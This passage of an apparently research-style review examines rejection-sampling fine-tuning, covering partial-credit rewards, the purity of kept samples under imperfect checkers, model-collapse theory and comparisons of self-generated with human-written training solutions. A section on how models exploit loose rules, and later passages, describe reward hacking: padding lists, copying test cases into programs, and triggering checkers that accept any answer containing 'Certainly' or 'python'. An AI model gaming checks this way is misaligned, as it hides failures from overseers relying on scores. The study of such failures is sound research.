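They tested the method on writing code that is both correct and fast, using 20,000 solutions from an existing dataset. Scores range from 0 for code that fails its tests to 1 for the fastest code. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.714 with the new method, 0.563 after SFT on the best quarter of the solutions, and 0.602 with a form of reward weighting. The new method also beat SFT at every cut-off they tried, so its larger training set doesn't explain its lead. Because the model didn't write the solutions itself, this is evidence about mixed-quality data in general rather than about RFT. It suggests that imperfect examples are more useful when the prompt indicates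 how good they are, which plain RFT prompts never do.

### Partial credit against all-or-nothing scoring

Direct comparisons of partial credit with pass/fail scoring come mostly from reinforcement learning, and their results disagree. Partial credit helped most clearly on *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests on details of text, such as counting letters or writing a sentence of an exact length. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 11.7% before training, 16.1% after GRPO with a pass/fail reward and 20.4% after GRPO with a finer-grained one. Nearly all of the additional gain was on tasks about whole words and sentences, where the model scored 17.4% with the pass/fail reward and 25.1% with the finer-grained one. On tasks about the internal structure of words and characters, the scores were 14.8% and 15.7%. Near misses may be more informative for counting words than for solving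 a riddle about a character's shape.

*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter model trained to use tools performed almost equally well whether it received credit only for exact answers or partial credit for overlapping words. The comparison changed both the warm-up targets and the reinforcement learning reward. The average score over five benchmarks was 48.0 with exact-answer credit and 48.2 with partial credit. Partial credit raised scores by 1.2 and 1.8 points on two benchmarks that require combining facts, so scores on the other three must have fallen by about two points in total.

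Partial credit can also hold a model back. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked a small model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the half points could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could lead it to learn both. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well. Exceptions included cases where partial credit succeeded and the strict reward failed.

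Their explanation is that training strengthens an answer in proportion to both how good it is and how often the model writes it. A mediocre answer that the model writes often can therefore gain faster than an excellent one it rarely writes. A loose cut-off in RFT has a similar effect. If 40% of samples follow only the easy instruction and 2% follow both, a cut-off that accepts half marks puts 20 half-right answers in the data for every fully right one.

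Otherwise, results from reinforcement learning carry over poorly to RFT, because GRPO compares each sample's reward with the average for the same prompt. The eight invoice samples have an average reward of 0.09, so GRPO makes a record with three correct fields, which earns 0.25, more likely. If the model improves until five samples have all four fields right and the other three have three right, the average rises to 0.41, and GRPO makes the same record less likely. RFT with a cut-off at zero would train the model to imitate that record in both cases.

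Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded this reversal in *AUXSPEC* while training models to write programs and formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. Their reward rose in stages: 0.1 for output that failed to compile, 0.2 for output that compiled but failed its tests, 0.4 for output that passed the tests but failed a final quality review by language models, and 1 for fully accepted output. Correct but slow programs received 0.5. In groups of 16 samples, a slow program counted as above average only when fewer than two samples had passed every stage. For the 27-billion-parameter model, slow programs rose from 14.5% of correct programs to 67.4%, then fell to 0.4% as fast ones became common.

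The staged reward also gave the models more to learn from. For specifications, 37% of the larger model's groups and 47% of the smaller model's had no fully accepted sample, so the models would have learned nothing from those groups under a pass/fail reward. The staged reward distinguished between samples in more than 86% of them. These figures measure how often training had a signal, but not how much that signal improved accuracy.

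Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues ran three rounds of a procedure much like RFT, keeping only fully accepted outputs. Yu and colleagues did the same with their weather questions. Both teams had partial scores but used them only in reinforcement learning, where a mediocre answer can later become less likely, and not to choose answers for imitation. Neither team tested whether a looser cut-off would have produced a better model, which is the comparison needed to test the claim about noisy data.

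### How models exploit loose rules

A scoring rule is loose if an answer can score well without doing the task properly. If some of a model's samples take a shortcut by chance and pass, training makes the shortcut more common. On the invoices, three easy fields and a random guess at the total always earn 0.25, so with a cut-off at zero a model could keep passing without learning to read totals.

In a rejection-sampling experiment, Huang and colleagues removed the points for good citations and rewarded only the inclusion of key facts. On one set of questions, the share of key facts included rose slightly, from 40.2% to 41.3%, but the share of sentences supported by their sources fell from 77.7% to 49.5%. On questions that ask for a list, answers grew from 11.2 to 15.3 tokens on average. The share of correct items they included rose from 17.5% to 23.1%, but the share of listed items that were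 correct fell from 20.7% to 18.1%. The rule gave points for correct items and took none away for wrong ones, so longer lists scored better.

Partial credit gives models more ways to earn reward without a correct answer, because it rewards steps as well as results. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models in reinforcement learning often repeat early steps that are known to earn partial credit. Its scoring scheme for a calculus problem therefore deducts 0.3 for repeating steps without reaching the answer. The same scheme gives 0.6 to the wrong answer 118, when the correct answer is 117, because getting 118 requires nearly all of the right work. RFT with a cut-off of 0.5 would, by design, include that wrong answer in the training data.

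Closing such loopholes takes many specific rules. Wang and colleagues gave no reward to programs that had the test cases copied into them, and ignored tests that would pass whatever the model wrote. They also had to set the partial scores carefully. Specifications that restated an algorithm instead of describing the problem received 0.1, which was always below average, but a score of 0.3 would have been above average in groups where no sample passed. Even with these precautions, the 9-billion-parameter model was still writing many slow programs at the end of training. Its success rate on programs was 77.1%, but only 44.7% if slow programs counted as failures. For the 27-billion-parameter model, which found fast solutions more often, the figures were 94.8% and 88.0%.

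RFT can only copy shortcuts that already appear among its samples, but it can make them much more common in a single round. Suppose 5% of samples use a shortcut that always passes, and the other 95% are genuine attempts that pass 20% of the time. The shortcut then makes up 21% of the kept samples.

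## Theory of what filtering does to errors

A shortcut that grows from 5% of samples to 21% in one round could keep growing in later rounds or die out. If the model copies its training data faithfully, we can work out which will happen using basic probability. Published theory sometimes relaxes that assumption, but it also adds others.

### What a training step increases

Take one prompt $x$ and let $C$ be the set of answers that score above the cut-off. The model's chance of passing is the total probability of those answers:

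$$P_\theta = \sum_{y \in C} p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that a training step on kept samples moves the model, on average, in the direction that raises $\log P_\theta$ fastest:

$$\nabla \log P_\theta = \frac{\sum_{y \in C} \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_\theta} = \frac{\sum_{y \in C} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_\theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \mid y \in C\right]$$

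The middle step uses the rule that the gradient of $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$. The last expression is the average fine-tuning gradient over the samples that pass. So the method raises the chance that a sample passes rather than the average score.

This has a practical consequence for graded rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, describe where the update would end with unlimited samples and a perfect fit. The new model is the old one restricted to passing answers:

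$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) / P_{\text{old}} & \text{if } y \in C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the invoice example with a cut-off at zero, three of the five kept records had one wrong field and the other two were perfect, so the new model would write records with one wrong field 60% of the time and perfect ones 40%. Its average score would rise from 0.09 to 0.35 and then stop rising, because every answer would pass the cut-off and another round of filtering would remove nothing. Training the model to maximize its average score would keep shifting it towards perfect records.

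The identity averages over each prompt's kept samples separately. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes the RFT objective in the more usual pooled form, where every correct sample has weight 1 whichever prompt it answers. The average gradient for a prompt is then $\nabla P_\theta$, which is the gradient above multiplied by $P_\theta$, and this extra factor is the same bias towards easy prompts.

Hard prompts also lose weight because they often have no passing sample. At a 1% pass rate, 32 attempts all fail 72% of the time, which leaves the prompt with 28% of its full influence on average. The identity is exact only for the first training step, when the samples still come from the model being trained, but RFT usually takes many steps on a fixed dataset, and several versions restart from the base model.

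### How clean the kept answers are

An answer can pass without being right. Let $p$ be the share of a prompt's samples that are right, $t$ the chance that a right answer passes, and $f$ the chance that a wrong one passes. Right answers that pass make up $pt$ of all samples, and wrong answers that pass make up $(1-p)f$. The share of kept samples that are right, or the purity of the data, is

$$\text{purity} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

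With $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.1$, the formula gives:

| Right answers among all samples | Right answers among kept samples |
|---|---|
| 80% | 97% |
| 30% | 80% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 1% | 9% |

The checker is equally accurate in every row, but most of the answers it keeps for the hardest prompts are wrong. More than half of the kept answers are correct only if $p$ exceeds $f/(t+f)$, which is 9.5% here.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) analyses the case where every right answer passes, and warns that drawing more samples brings in more false positives. More samples don't change the purity for any one prompt, but they change which prompts enter the data. For the prompt in the bottom row of the table, a single attempt passes 11% of the time, but 32 attempts yield at least one passing answer 97% of the time, and most of the passing answers are wrong.

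The formula also covers partial credit. If a sample is right only when all four invoice fields are correct, two of the eight samples are right and both pass, so $p = 0.25$ and $t = 1$. Three of the six wrong samples also pass because they score above zero, so $f = 0.5$ and the purity is 40%. Lowering the cut-off therefore has the same effect as using a less accurate checker, even though the program correctly identified every wrong field.

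### Random errors shrink and systematic errors can grow

If the next model copies the kept data exactly, its share of right answers $p'$ equals the purity. The odds of a right answer are then multiplied by $t/f$ each round:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{t}{f} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With the same values of $t$ and $f$, the multiplier is 9.5. A model that starts with 5% right answers reaches 33% after one round, 83% after two and 98% after three. Data that is two-thirds wrong can thus improve a model whose own answers were 95% wrong. The wrong answers don't contribute to the improvement, since the model would have reached 100% in one round if the checker had rejected all of them.

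The calculation assumes that every wrong answer has the same 10% chance of passing each time the model writes one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors random, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the answer is right, not on the prompt or anything else about the answer's content. Systematic errors do depend on the prompt or the content, as when a checker accepts any answer that contains a certain word. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a model can learn during training to trigger a systematic error but not a random one.

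Two checkers with the same error rates can therefore have quite different effects. Suppose 30% of samples are correct and these pass 95% of the time. With the first checker, every wrong answer has a 10% chance of passing. With the second, 5% of all samples contain an error that always passes, and the other wrong answers pass about 3% of the time, so $f$ is also 0.1 at the start.

| Round | Right answers, random errors | Right answers, one error that always passes |
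|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 97% | 84% |
| 3 | More than 99% | 84% |
| 10 | More than 99% | 78% |

The first round looks the same in both cases. After that, right answers slowly lose share to the error that always passes, because the checker occasionally rejects a right answer.

Results from reinforcement learning mostly agree with this division. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO with random checker errors and find that the outcome depends on the sign of $t - f$. Wrong answers die out if it is positive, with noise mainly slowing this down, and take over if it is negative. In their Python programming experiments with artificial noise, accuracy switched from rising to falling where the theory predicted. This threshold is the same as in the odds rule, since $t/f > 1$ exactly when $t - f > 0$.

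Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors by training models on sums of several decimal numbers. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly affected the final accuracy. So did a rule that rejected right answers in a common format, because the model learned to avoid the format. Wrongly accepted answers did lasting harm:

- When the checker accepted any answer within a fixed relative error of the truth, nearly all wrong answers were passing by about step 50, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with a perfect checker.
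- When it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy also stalled.
- When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text with an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

The first case most resembles partial credit with a low cut-off, because near misses earned full reward and training therefore put little pressure on the model to improve on them.

Errors in real test suites may be less damaging than these artificial ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tracked false positives from naturally incomplete tests during reinforcement learning. Their share stayed flat in two model families and drifted down in a third.

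### Can flawed reasoning fade under a fixed checker?

A rule-based checker normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so its errors are systematic, and a particular wrong answer either always passes or never does. If the model copies the accepted outputs exactly, the first round removes everything that fails and later rounds change nothing. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) similarly concludes that training on accepted outputs removes the errors the checker can detect and keeps the rest.

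But models also learn methods from the texts they copy, and they apply those methods to other prompts. A flawed method that happened to reach the right number once will usually reach wrong numbers elsewhere, and the filter will reject those answers. Flawed methods could therefore fade like random errors, even if a flawed text with the right number would pass the filter every time.

*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proves that the share of flawed traces shrinks over successive rounds in a simplified version of the STaR loop. Its smallest example has two questions, each needing two reasoning steps, with two possible results per step. Two wrong steps cancel out and give the right answer. If the model takes the right step 60% of the time, 36% of traces are right throughout, 16% reach the right answer through two errors, and the checker rejects the rest. Flawed traces make up 31% of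 the kept data. With retraining after each round, their share falls to 16% in the second round, 4% in the third and 0.2% in the fourth.

In this example, the model sees only the result of the previous step, not the question, so it cannot tell whether the first step was right. A wrong second step leads to a correct final answer if the first step was also wrong, but to an incorrect one if the first step was right. Right first steps are more common, so wrong second steps fail more often than they succeed, and filtering makes them rarer.

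The general theorem covers any number of steps. It requires the model to start out better than random guessing at every step, with at most one exception. It also assumes that training reproduces the kept data exactly and that, at each step, all wrong results are equally likely.

The most important assumption is that the model has no access to the question after the first step. Chang and colleagues show that if the second step can depend on both the question and the first step, the model needs only one round to learn to go from a wrong first step straight to the right answer. Flawed traces then stay in the data forever. With the starting probabilities above, every final answer would be right, but 31% of the traces would still be flawed.

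In their experiments with GPT-2 and two other small models, the share of flawed traces fell, but each model could see only the previous step, which enforced the main assumption. Ordinary language models can see the whole question. Chang and colleagues argue that practical reasoning still depends mostly on the last few steps. However, the models trained on swapped traces answered 82% of problems correctly without one valid trace, so a model can learn to reach right answers despite its written reasoning.

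### How much error the training data can contain

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, ask how good a filter must be to prevent model collapse, the decline that can follow when models train on generated data. They study a classifier that learns to separate two groups of points from labels written by another model. A filter keeps right labels at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. With unlimited data, the new classifier reaches perfect accuracy if the share of wrong labels before filtering satisfies

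$$1 - p < \frac{1}{1 + f/t}$$

Above that limit its accuracy is zero, because it learns the opposite of every label. Rearranging the condition gives $pt > (1-p)f$, so more than half of the kept labels must be correct. Below the limit, noisy labels do exactly as well as clean ones.

This requirement is stricter than the odds rule's, which predicts some improvement whenever $t$ is larger than $f$. They differ because a classifier with two labels learns to output the more common one, while a model that samples its answers can reproduce the proportions in its data. Language models also have an advantage over the classifier when their wrong answers are spread over many possibilities, because the right answer can then be the most common without being in the majority.

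In Feng and colleagues' simulations with limited data, about 10,000 examples selected by a weak filter gave better results than larger sets. More data reduces random variation but can't correct errors that the filter repeatedly lets through.

They also trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices. The starting model came within 1% of the truth on 20% of matrices. The filter kept all of these accurate predictions and a chosen fraction of the others. Without filtering, even 10 million generated examples produced a worse model than the one that generated them. With perfect filtering, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the old one when the filter let through roughly half of the inaccurate predictions. By the purity formula, only about a third of the training data was accurate at that point.

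That result is more favourable to noisy data than the theorem, which would require most labels to be right. This is probably because many of the wrong predictions were near misses. The starting model was within 2% of the truth on 67% of matrices, and small errors in different directions can partly cancel during training. Partial credit may work equally well where errors scatter around the truth, but repeated errors, such as three identical wrong dates on an invoice, don't cancel.

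In a second experiment, Llama-2 wrote news summaries, and different filters selected some of them for training. A model trained on the 12.5% that best matched human-written summaries beat one trained on the entire human-written set. Llama-3, a stronger summariser, was no better than random selection as a filter, while Llama-2's own probabilities worked better. A filter's usefulness therefore depends on whether it can detect the errors of the model that wrote the data, and a model that is better at the task can't necessarily do this.

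### Where repeated filtering ends

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows the loop over many rounds in linear regression, where the model estimates a set of coefficients. The checker has its own estimate and accepts only data points that roughly agree with it. In early rounds, this can improve the model by removing random variation. If the amount of data per round keeps growing, the model's estimate eventually converges to the checker's, including any bias. A stricter checker speeds up convergence but doesn't change the final estimate.

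An image experiment showed both effects. The generator was first trained on 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained for 40 rounds on the 10% of its images that a checker rated most realistic. With a good checker, the images improved quickly and then levelled off near the quality of a model trained on 60,000 real pictures. With weaker checkers, improvement stopped early or reversed.

Some selection methods keep using differences in score among acceptable answers. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study users who choose one output from several, with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. If users choose from a large number of outputs, the next model follows

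$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)}$$

On the invoices, a perfect record scores 0.25 more than one with a single wrong field, so the odds of producing the perfect record rather than the flawed one would grow by a factor of $e^{0.25}$, or 1.28, each round. A fixed cut-off leaves those odds unchanged. Ferbach and colleagues prove that repeated selection of this kind drives the average reward to its maximum, but that the model also loses diversity and ends up producing only top-scoring outputs. Mixing real data into every round limits how far the model drifts, and the average reward still rises above its starting level.

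Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extend the loop to include users who select outputs by a different reward, possibly to sabotage the model. The loop still improves the true reward if the two rewards are positively correlated across the model's outputs. If they are negatively correlated, improvement is no longer guaranteed, even with real data added. A checker that favours long answers could therefore be harmless while longer answers tend to be better, but become harmful once the model has learned to pad its answers.

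### Whether any theorem says that noise helps

These theorems show that a model can improve despite errors, not that wrong answers make it more robust than clean ones would. Rad and colleagues find that noise slows learning, Feng and colleagues that it is harmless up to a limit, and Chang and colleagues that flawed traces disappear under certain conditions. When Chang and colleagues call STaR robust, they mean that it tolerates wrong steps in its training data.

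The theorems also cover only the kind of problem used in training, not corrupted prompts or unfamiliar problems. Chang and colleagues prove improvement on the training questions themselves, and Feng and colleagues draw their test points from the same distribution as their training points.

Liu and colleagues come closest to a theoretical case for a loose cut-off, because their analysis includes the cost of having too little data. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, all prompts are equally hard, and the model answers each prompt once. If $n$ samples score at least $\tau$, then with high probability the new model's average score is at least

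$$\tau\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Lowering $\tau$ reduces the first factor but increases $n$. To see the trade-off, set $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$ to 50, score invoices by their share of correct fields, and let each field be right half the time:

| Prompts | Correct fields required | Kept samples | Guaranteed average score |
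|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 4 | 200 | 0.29 |
| 3,200 | 3 or more | 1,000 | 0.51 |
| 32,000 | 4 | 2,000 | 0.78 |
| 32,000 | 3 or more | 10,000 | 0.68 |

The loose cut-off has the better guarantee with few prompts, but the strict one does with ten times as many. These guarantees are lower limits, so actual scores could rank differently. The loose cut-off's advantage comes entirely from its larger number of samples. If all 1,000 samples in the second row had been perfect, the guarantee would have been 0.68 instead of 0.51.

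Chang and colleagues present one case as a failure, but it offers a better argument that the errors themselves help. When the model can see the question, flawed traces teach it to reach the right answer after a wrong first step. A model trained only on clean traces would never have practised this, and might do worse if something caused it to take a wrong step. But the example contains only questions that the model has already trained on, so it could be remembering their answers. The benefit would count as robustness only if the model also recovered from errors on new questions.

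## Comparisons with curated data

The most direct test of whether errors help would be to train two copies of the same model, one on its own answers and the other on curated ones. The two sets would need the same prompts, number of examples and writing style, so that they differed only in their errors. In most published comparisons, the sets also differ in other ways, so each comparison can rule out only some of the alternative explanations for a gain.

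### Adding sampled answers to human ones

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models on about 7,400 human-written solutions to GSM8K's grade-school problems, then on larger sets that added sampled solutions. For the smaller models, adding a model's own kept samples from 100 attempts per problem brought the total to about 47,000. Pooling samples from four models brought it to 104,000. Test accuracy was:

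| Model | Human solutions only | With its own samples | With samples from four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 49.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 52.1% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 55.4% |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 56.5% |
| LLaMA-65B | 59.3% | Not tested | 59.0% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 63.2% | Not tested | 62.3% |

Adding the models' own sampled answers to the training data improved the four smallest models by 4.8 to 6.1 points but did not improve the 33-billion-parameter model. Because the human solutions stayed in the data, these gains show that sampled answers can supplement curated ones, but not that they are better.

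Training on the larger set also took about six times as many steps, since every run made three passes over its data. Longer training alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because when Yuan and colleagues trained on half of the human solutions, all seven models were less accurate after six passes than after three.

Per example, the sampled solutions seem to have improved the models less than the human ones did. Training on the full human set instead of half of it raised the four smallest models' scores by 4.7 to 7.0 points, about as much as adding 40,000 sampled solutions did. If doubling the human set again added the same amount, the extra 7,400 examples would help as much as those 40,000 samples. One likely reason, which Yuan and colleagues point out, is that sampling more solutions adds no new questions.

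Training on the pooled samples instead of its own improved LLaMA-7B by 7.6 points, but LLaMA-2-13B by only 0.6. The pool was equally varied for both, so variety alone can't explain the difference. LLaMA-7B was the weakest of the four models that contributed samples, so it may have benefited from better models' solutions or just had more room to improve.

Some of the kept solutions contained errors that the checker didn't detect. As an example of useful variety, Yuan and colleagues print three sampled solutions to a problem about a German class. Eight students are enrolled and eight more become interested, but a quarter of the newcomers drop out and two more students leave, so 12 remain at that point. The correct final answer, after later changes in enrollment, is 19. One solution calculates the 12 correctly. Another also gets 12, but by taking a quarter of all 16 students and omitting the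 two who left. The third gets 10, later leaves out two other students who dropped out, and then adds 10 students for no reason, which brings it back to the right total. All three passed because they reach 19 and their arithmetic is valid. No run excluded such solutions, so it is unclear from the results whether they helped or hurt.

Another experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows that self-generated data can lower accuracy. A model's wrong solution is sometimes the right solution to a slightly different question, for instance when the model misreads 150% as 15%, so they trained a model to write new questions that fit existing solutions. LLaMA-7B did worst when trained on these pairs alone, and mixing them with the human data gave lower accuracy than the human data alone. From a few examples, they identified two possible reasons: some of the solutions were not logically sound, and a new question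 might not fit its solution. The mixed set was larger and included new questions and model-written text, so these features alone do not guarantee a gain in accuracy.

They also trained a model to revise its own sampled solutions, with the sampled solution in the prompt and the human solution as the target. With one sampled solution per problem, accuracy rose only from 35.90% to 36.09%, and using more samples lowered it. Choosing the sampled solution least like the human one worked better and consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning. The errors were in the prompts, so these results are evidence only about input noise.

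### Replacing human answers one for one

Singh and colleagues replaced the human solutions with the model's own correct ones instead of adding to them. PaLM 2 models fine-tuned this way did substantially better on MATH's competition problems and APPS's programming problems than those fine-tuned on human-written solutions. The method, ReST-EM, raised accuracy on MATH by 5.94 points for the small PaLM 2-S and 6.34 for the large PaLM 2-L. On APPS, it raised accuracy by 5.6 points for PaLM 2-S*, a small model for code, and 6.4 for PaLM 2-L. The larger model gained slightly more on both, whereas in Yuan and colleagues' experiments the gains shrank as models got stronger.

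These comparisons gave the model's solutions an advantage, because the training data could include up to ten of them per problem but usually only one human solution. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test on the roughly 5,000 MATH questions that the model had solved at least once. One training set had the human solution to each question, and the other had one of the model's correct solutions, chosen at random. Training on the model's solutions still gave better results.

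Neither more data nor having several solutions to each question can explain this result, but closeness to the model and learned formatting still can. False positives may also have been more common in the model's solutions, but Singh and colleagues did not measure their rate or train on a set without them.

The test also left out about 2,500 questions that the model never solved, so it shows only that model-written solutions work better on questions the model can solve. Human solutions may be most valuable on the questions left out. Differences between single training runs can also be misleading. In another experiment, training on 4,000 questions gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000. Singh and colleagues suggest variance in fine-tuning as a possible cause, but repeating the runs to measure it was too expensive.

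Using more samples and three rounds on the same 5,000 questions improved the model further. Extra data and variety therefore seem to help in addition to whatever makes a single model-written solution better than a human one.

Singh and colleagues suspected that the model's solutions worked better because they were closer to what it would write anyway. To see whether the benefit carried over to another model, they trained PaLM 2-S on solutions by the larger PaLM 2-L. Training on one PaLM 2-L solution per question gave better results than training on the human solutions, even though the human set covered more questions. With several solutions per question, PaLM 2-L's data gave better results than PaLM 2-S's own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the questions.

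A model can therefore benefit from model-written data without training on its own mistakes. Text from a related, stronger model can work even better than its own, which counts against the idea that the benefit comes from learning from its own errors. PaLM 2-S's own solutions were presumably closer to its usual output than PaLM 2-L's, so closeness to the model seems to be only one consideration.

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) uses the wrong solutions that RFT discards, and its full title gives the efficiency gain as eightfold. But the method is reinforcement learning, and *Shape of Thought* groups it with work that contrasts wrong solutions with right ones or uses them to train models that judge answers. As with RIFT's penalties, success with these methods is not evidence that training on noisy targets helps.

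### Human solutions in a model's words

*Shape of Thought* (December 2025) tested closeness more directly by having a model rewrite human solutions. It also compared human solutions with ones that a model wrote from scratch. Gemma-2-27B-IT attempted each problem 64 times, and smaller models trained on one of its correct answers per problem. Most of the model-written data came from a stronger model than the ones being trained, so these are not self-training results.

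The table shows accuracy on MATH and on MBPP, a set of short Python problems:

| Test and model | Human solutions | Human solutions, rewritten | Correct model-written solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 20% | 23% |
| MATH, Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 37% | 34% |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 28% | 29% |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 46% | 47% |

Training on the model-written solutions gave better results than training on the original human ones in every row. A larger dataset can't explain this on MATH, where there were 7,500 human solutions and only 5,809 model-written ones, or on MBPP, where each set had 354. Random variation between training runs is also unlikely to explain it. Over five runs, Gemma-2-2B averaged 16.2% on MATH with the human solutions and 22.3% with the model-written ones, with 95% intervals of ±0.6 points.

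The size of the advantage is less certain, ranging from 2 to 6 points for Gemma-2-2B as the batch size and learning rate varied. The accuracies in the table are also each model's highest on the test problems at any point in training, which makes both kinds of data look better than they would in normal use. Averaged over training, Gemma-2-2B scored 14% with the human solutions and 19% with the model-written ones.

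The model-written solutions may well have contained many errors. In a sample of ten with correct final answers, four had seriously flawed reasoning. In one, the model had to count the ways to choose four courses from a list. It counted the same case three times and missed the others, but still got the correct total of nine. Ten examples are too few to estimate the error rate reliably, but they make it likely that a noisier dataset gave better results than a clean one. The noise may not have caused the difference, because the datasets also differed in wording.

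Gemma-2-27B-IT reworded the human solutions, with instructions to keep the logic and the final answer. This improved accuracy in every row, even though no errors were deliberately added. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the reworded human solutions were the best training data.

If errors were useful in themselves, solutions the model wrote from scratch should consistently beat rewritten human ones. On MATH, they were 3 points better for Gemma-2-2B but 3 points worse for Gemma-2-9B. On MBPP they were 1 to 4 points better, but those programs had passed all their tests, so errors are unlikely to explain the advantage. The comparison is imperfect because the human solutions covered more of the MATH problems and the rewriting may have introduced mistakes.

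Closeness to the model may not fully explain the effect of rewriting either. On MATH, rewriting lowered perplexity by only about 3%, from 3.996 to 3.873, but the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 7 points. Formatting may have contributed, because the test prompt asks for a closing sentence that gives the final answer in a set form. In the published example, the rewritten solution has this sentence and the human one doesn't, so a model trained on rewritten solutions could learn to give its answers in the required form.

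Results on GSM8K suggest that presentation matters a lot for some models. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B solved 4% of the problems when given only instructions and 39% when the prompt included four worked examples, so it could apparently do much of the mathematics but needed to see how to answer. Fine-tuning on 594 human solutions also brought it to 39%, while fine-tuning on 594 model-written ones brought it to 58%. The model-written solutions must therefore have done more than the four examples could, though their format may still explain some of their advantage over the human ones.

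The study also includes a smaller comparison that is much closer to RFT, in which the models trained on their own correct solutions to MATH problems:

| Model | Own correct solutions | Best accuracy, human / own | Average accuracy, human / own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1,295 | 17% / 19% | 14% / 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,497 | 19% / 23% | 17% / 19% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5,264 | 56% / 55% | 52% / 52% |

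The human set had 7,500 solutions for every model. Gemma-2-2B did about as well when trained on roughly a sixth as many of its own solutions, and Llama-3.1-8B did somewhat better with less than half as many. A model's own answers can therefore be an efficient substitute for human ones, even though they leave out every problem the model failed to solve. But the differences in accuracy are small, since two points on a 500-problem test is only ten problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B already solved 53% before fine-tuning, and neither kind of data helped it much.

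### When sampled answers add nothing or do harm

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation*, found no benefit from RFT after training on curated data. Their models recommend short videos. Each prompt lists videos that a user has watched and a set of candidates, all as short codes rather than descriptions. The model explains its reasoning and ranks its ten best candidates. Exactly one candidate is a video that the user is known to have engaged with. If the model ranks that video in place $r$, the score is

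$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1/\log_2(1+r) & \text{if } r \le 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

First place earns 1, second 0.63 and fifth 0.39. In the main test, with 30 candidates, a random ranking averages 0.105.

The curated data came from Gemini-3.6-Flash, which saw written descriptions of the videos and knew the right answer. It wrote 11,031 training examples that passed checks on their format, length and grounding. For the RFT stage, each fine-tuned model then answered 6,000 new prompts eight times. The program kept the first valid answer that put the right video first, unless it merely copied the order in the prompt. This left just under 2,000 examples per model. The average scores for 400 test users were:

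| Model | Before fine-tuning | After curated data | After RFT as well | Change from RFT (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.114 | 0.225 | 0.223 | −0.002 (−0.028 to +0.023) |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.211 | −0.026 (−0.047 to −0.005) |

The smaller model's result is compatible with a modest gain or loss. The larger model became worse, and its interval excludes zero. These results show only that further training on their own answers failed to improve the RFT models. Those models had already trained on the curated data, so the results do not compare curated and self-generated data from the same starting point.

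Lucky guesses may explain part of the failure. A model that picks its top candidate at random from a list of ten has a 57% chance of being right at least once in eight independent tries. With 100 candidates, the chance is still 8%. Given the mix of list lengths in the 6,000 prompts, random guessing would have produced about 1,460 kept answers, three-quarters as many as the models produced. Many of the kept explanations could therefore be justifications of lucky guesses, and the checker had no way to detect this.

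Dropping the curated examples from the second stage may also have contributed to the decline. Yuan and colleagues included the human solutions in the training data and restarted from the pre-trained model, whereas Tang and colleagues continued from the fine-tuned model and trained it only on its own kept answers. No run tested whether mixing the two kinds of data would have prevented the decline.

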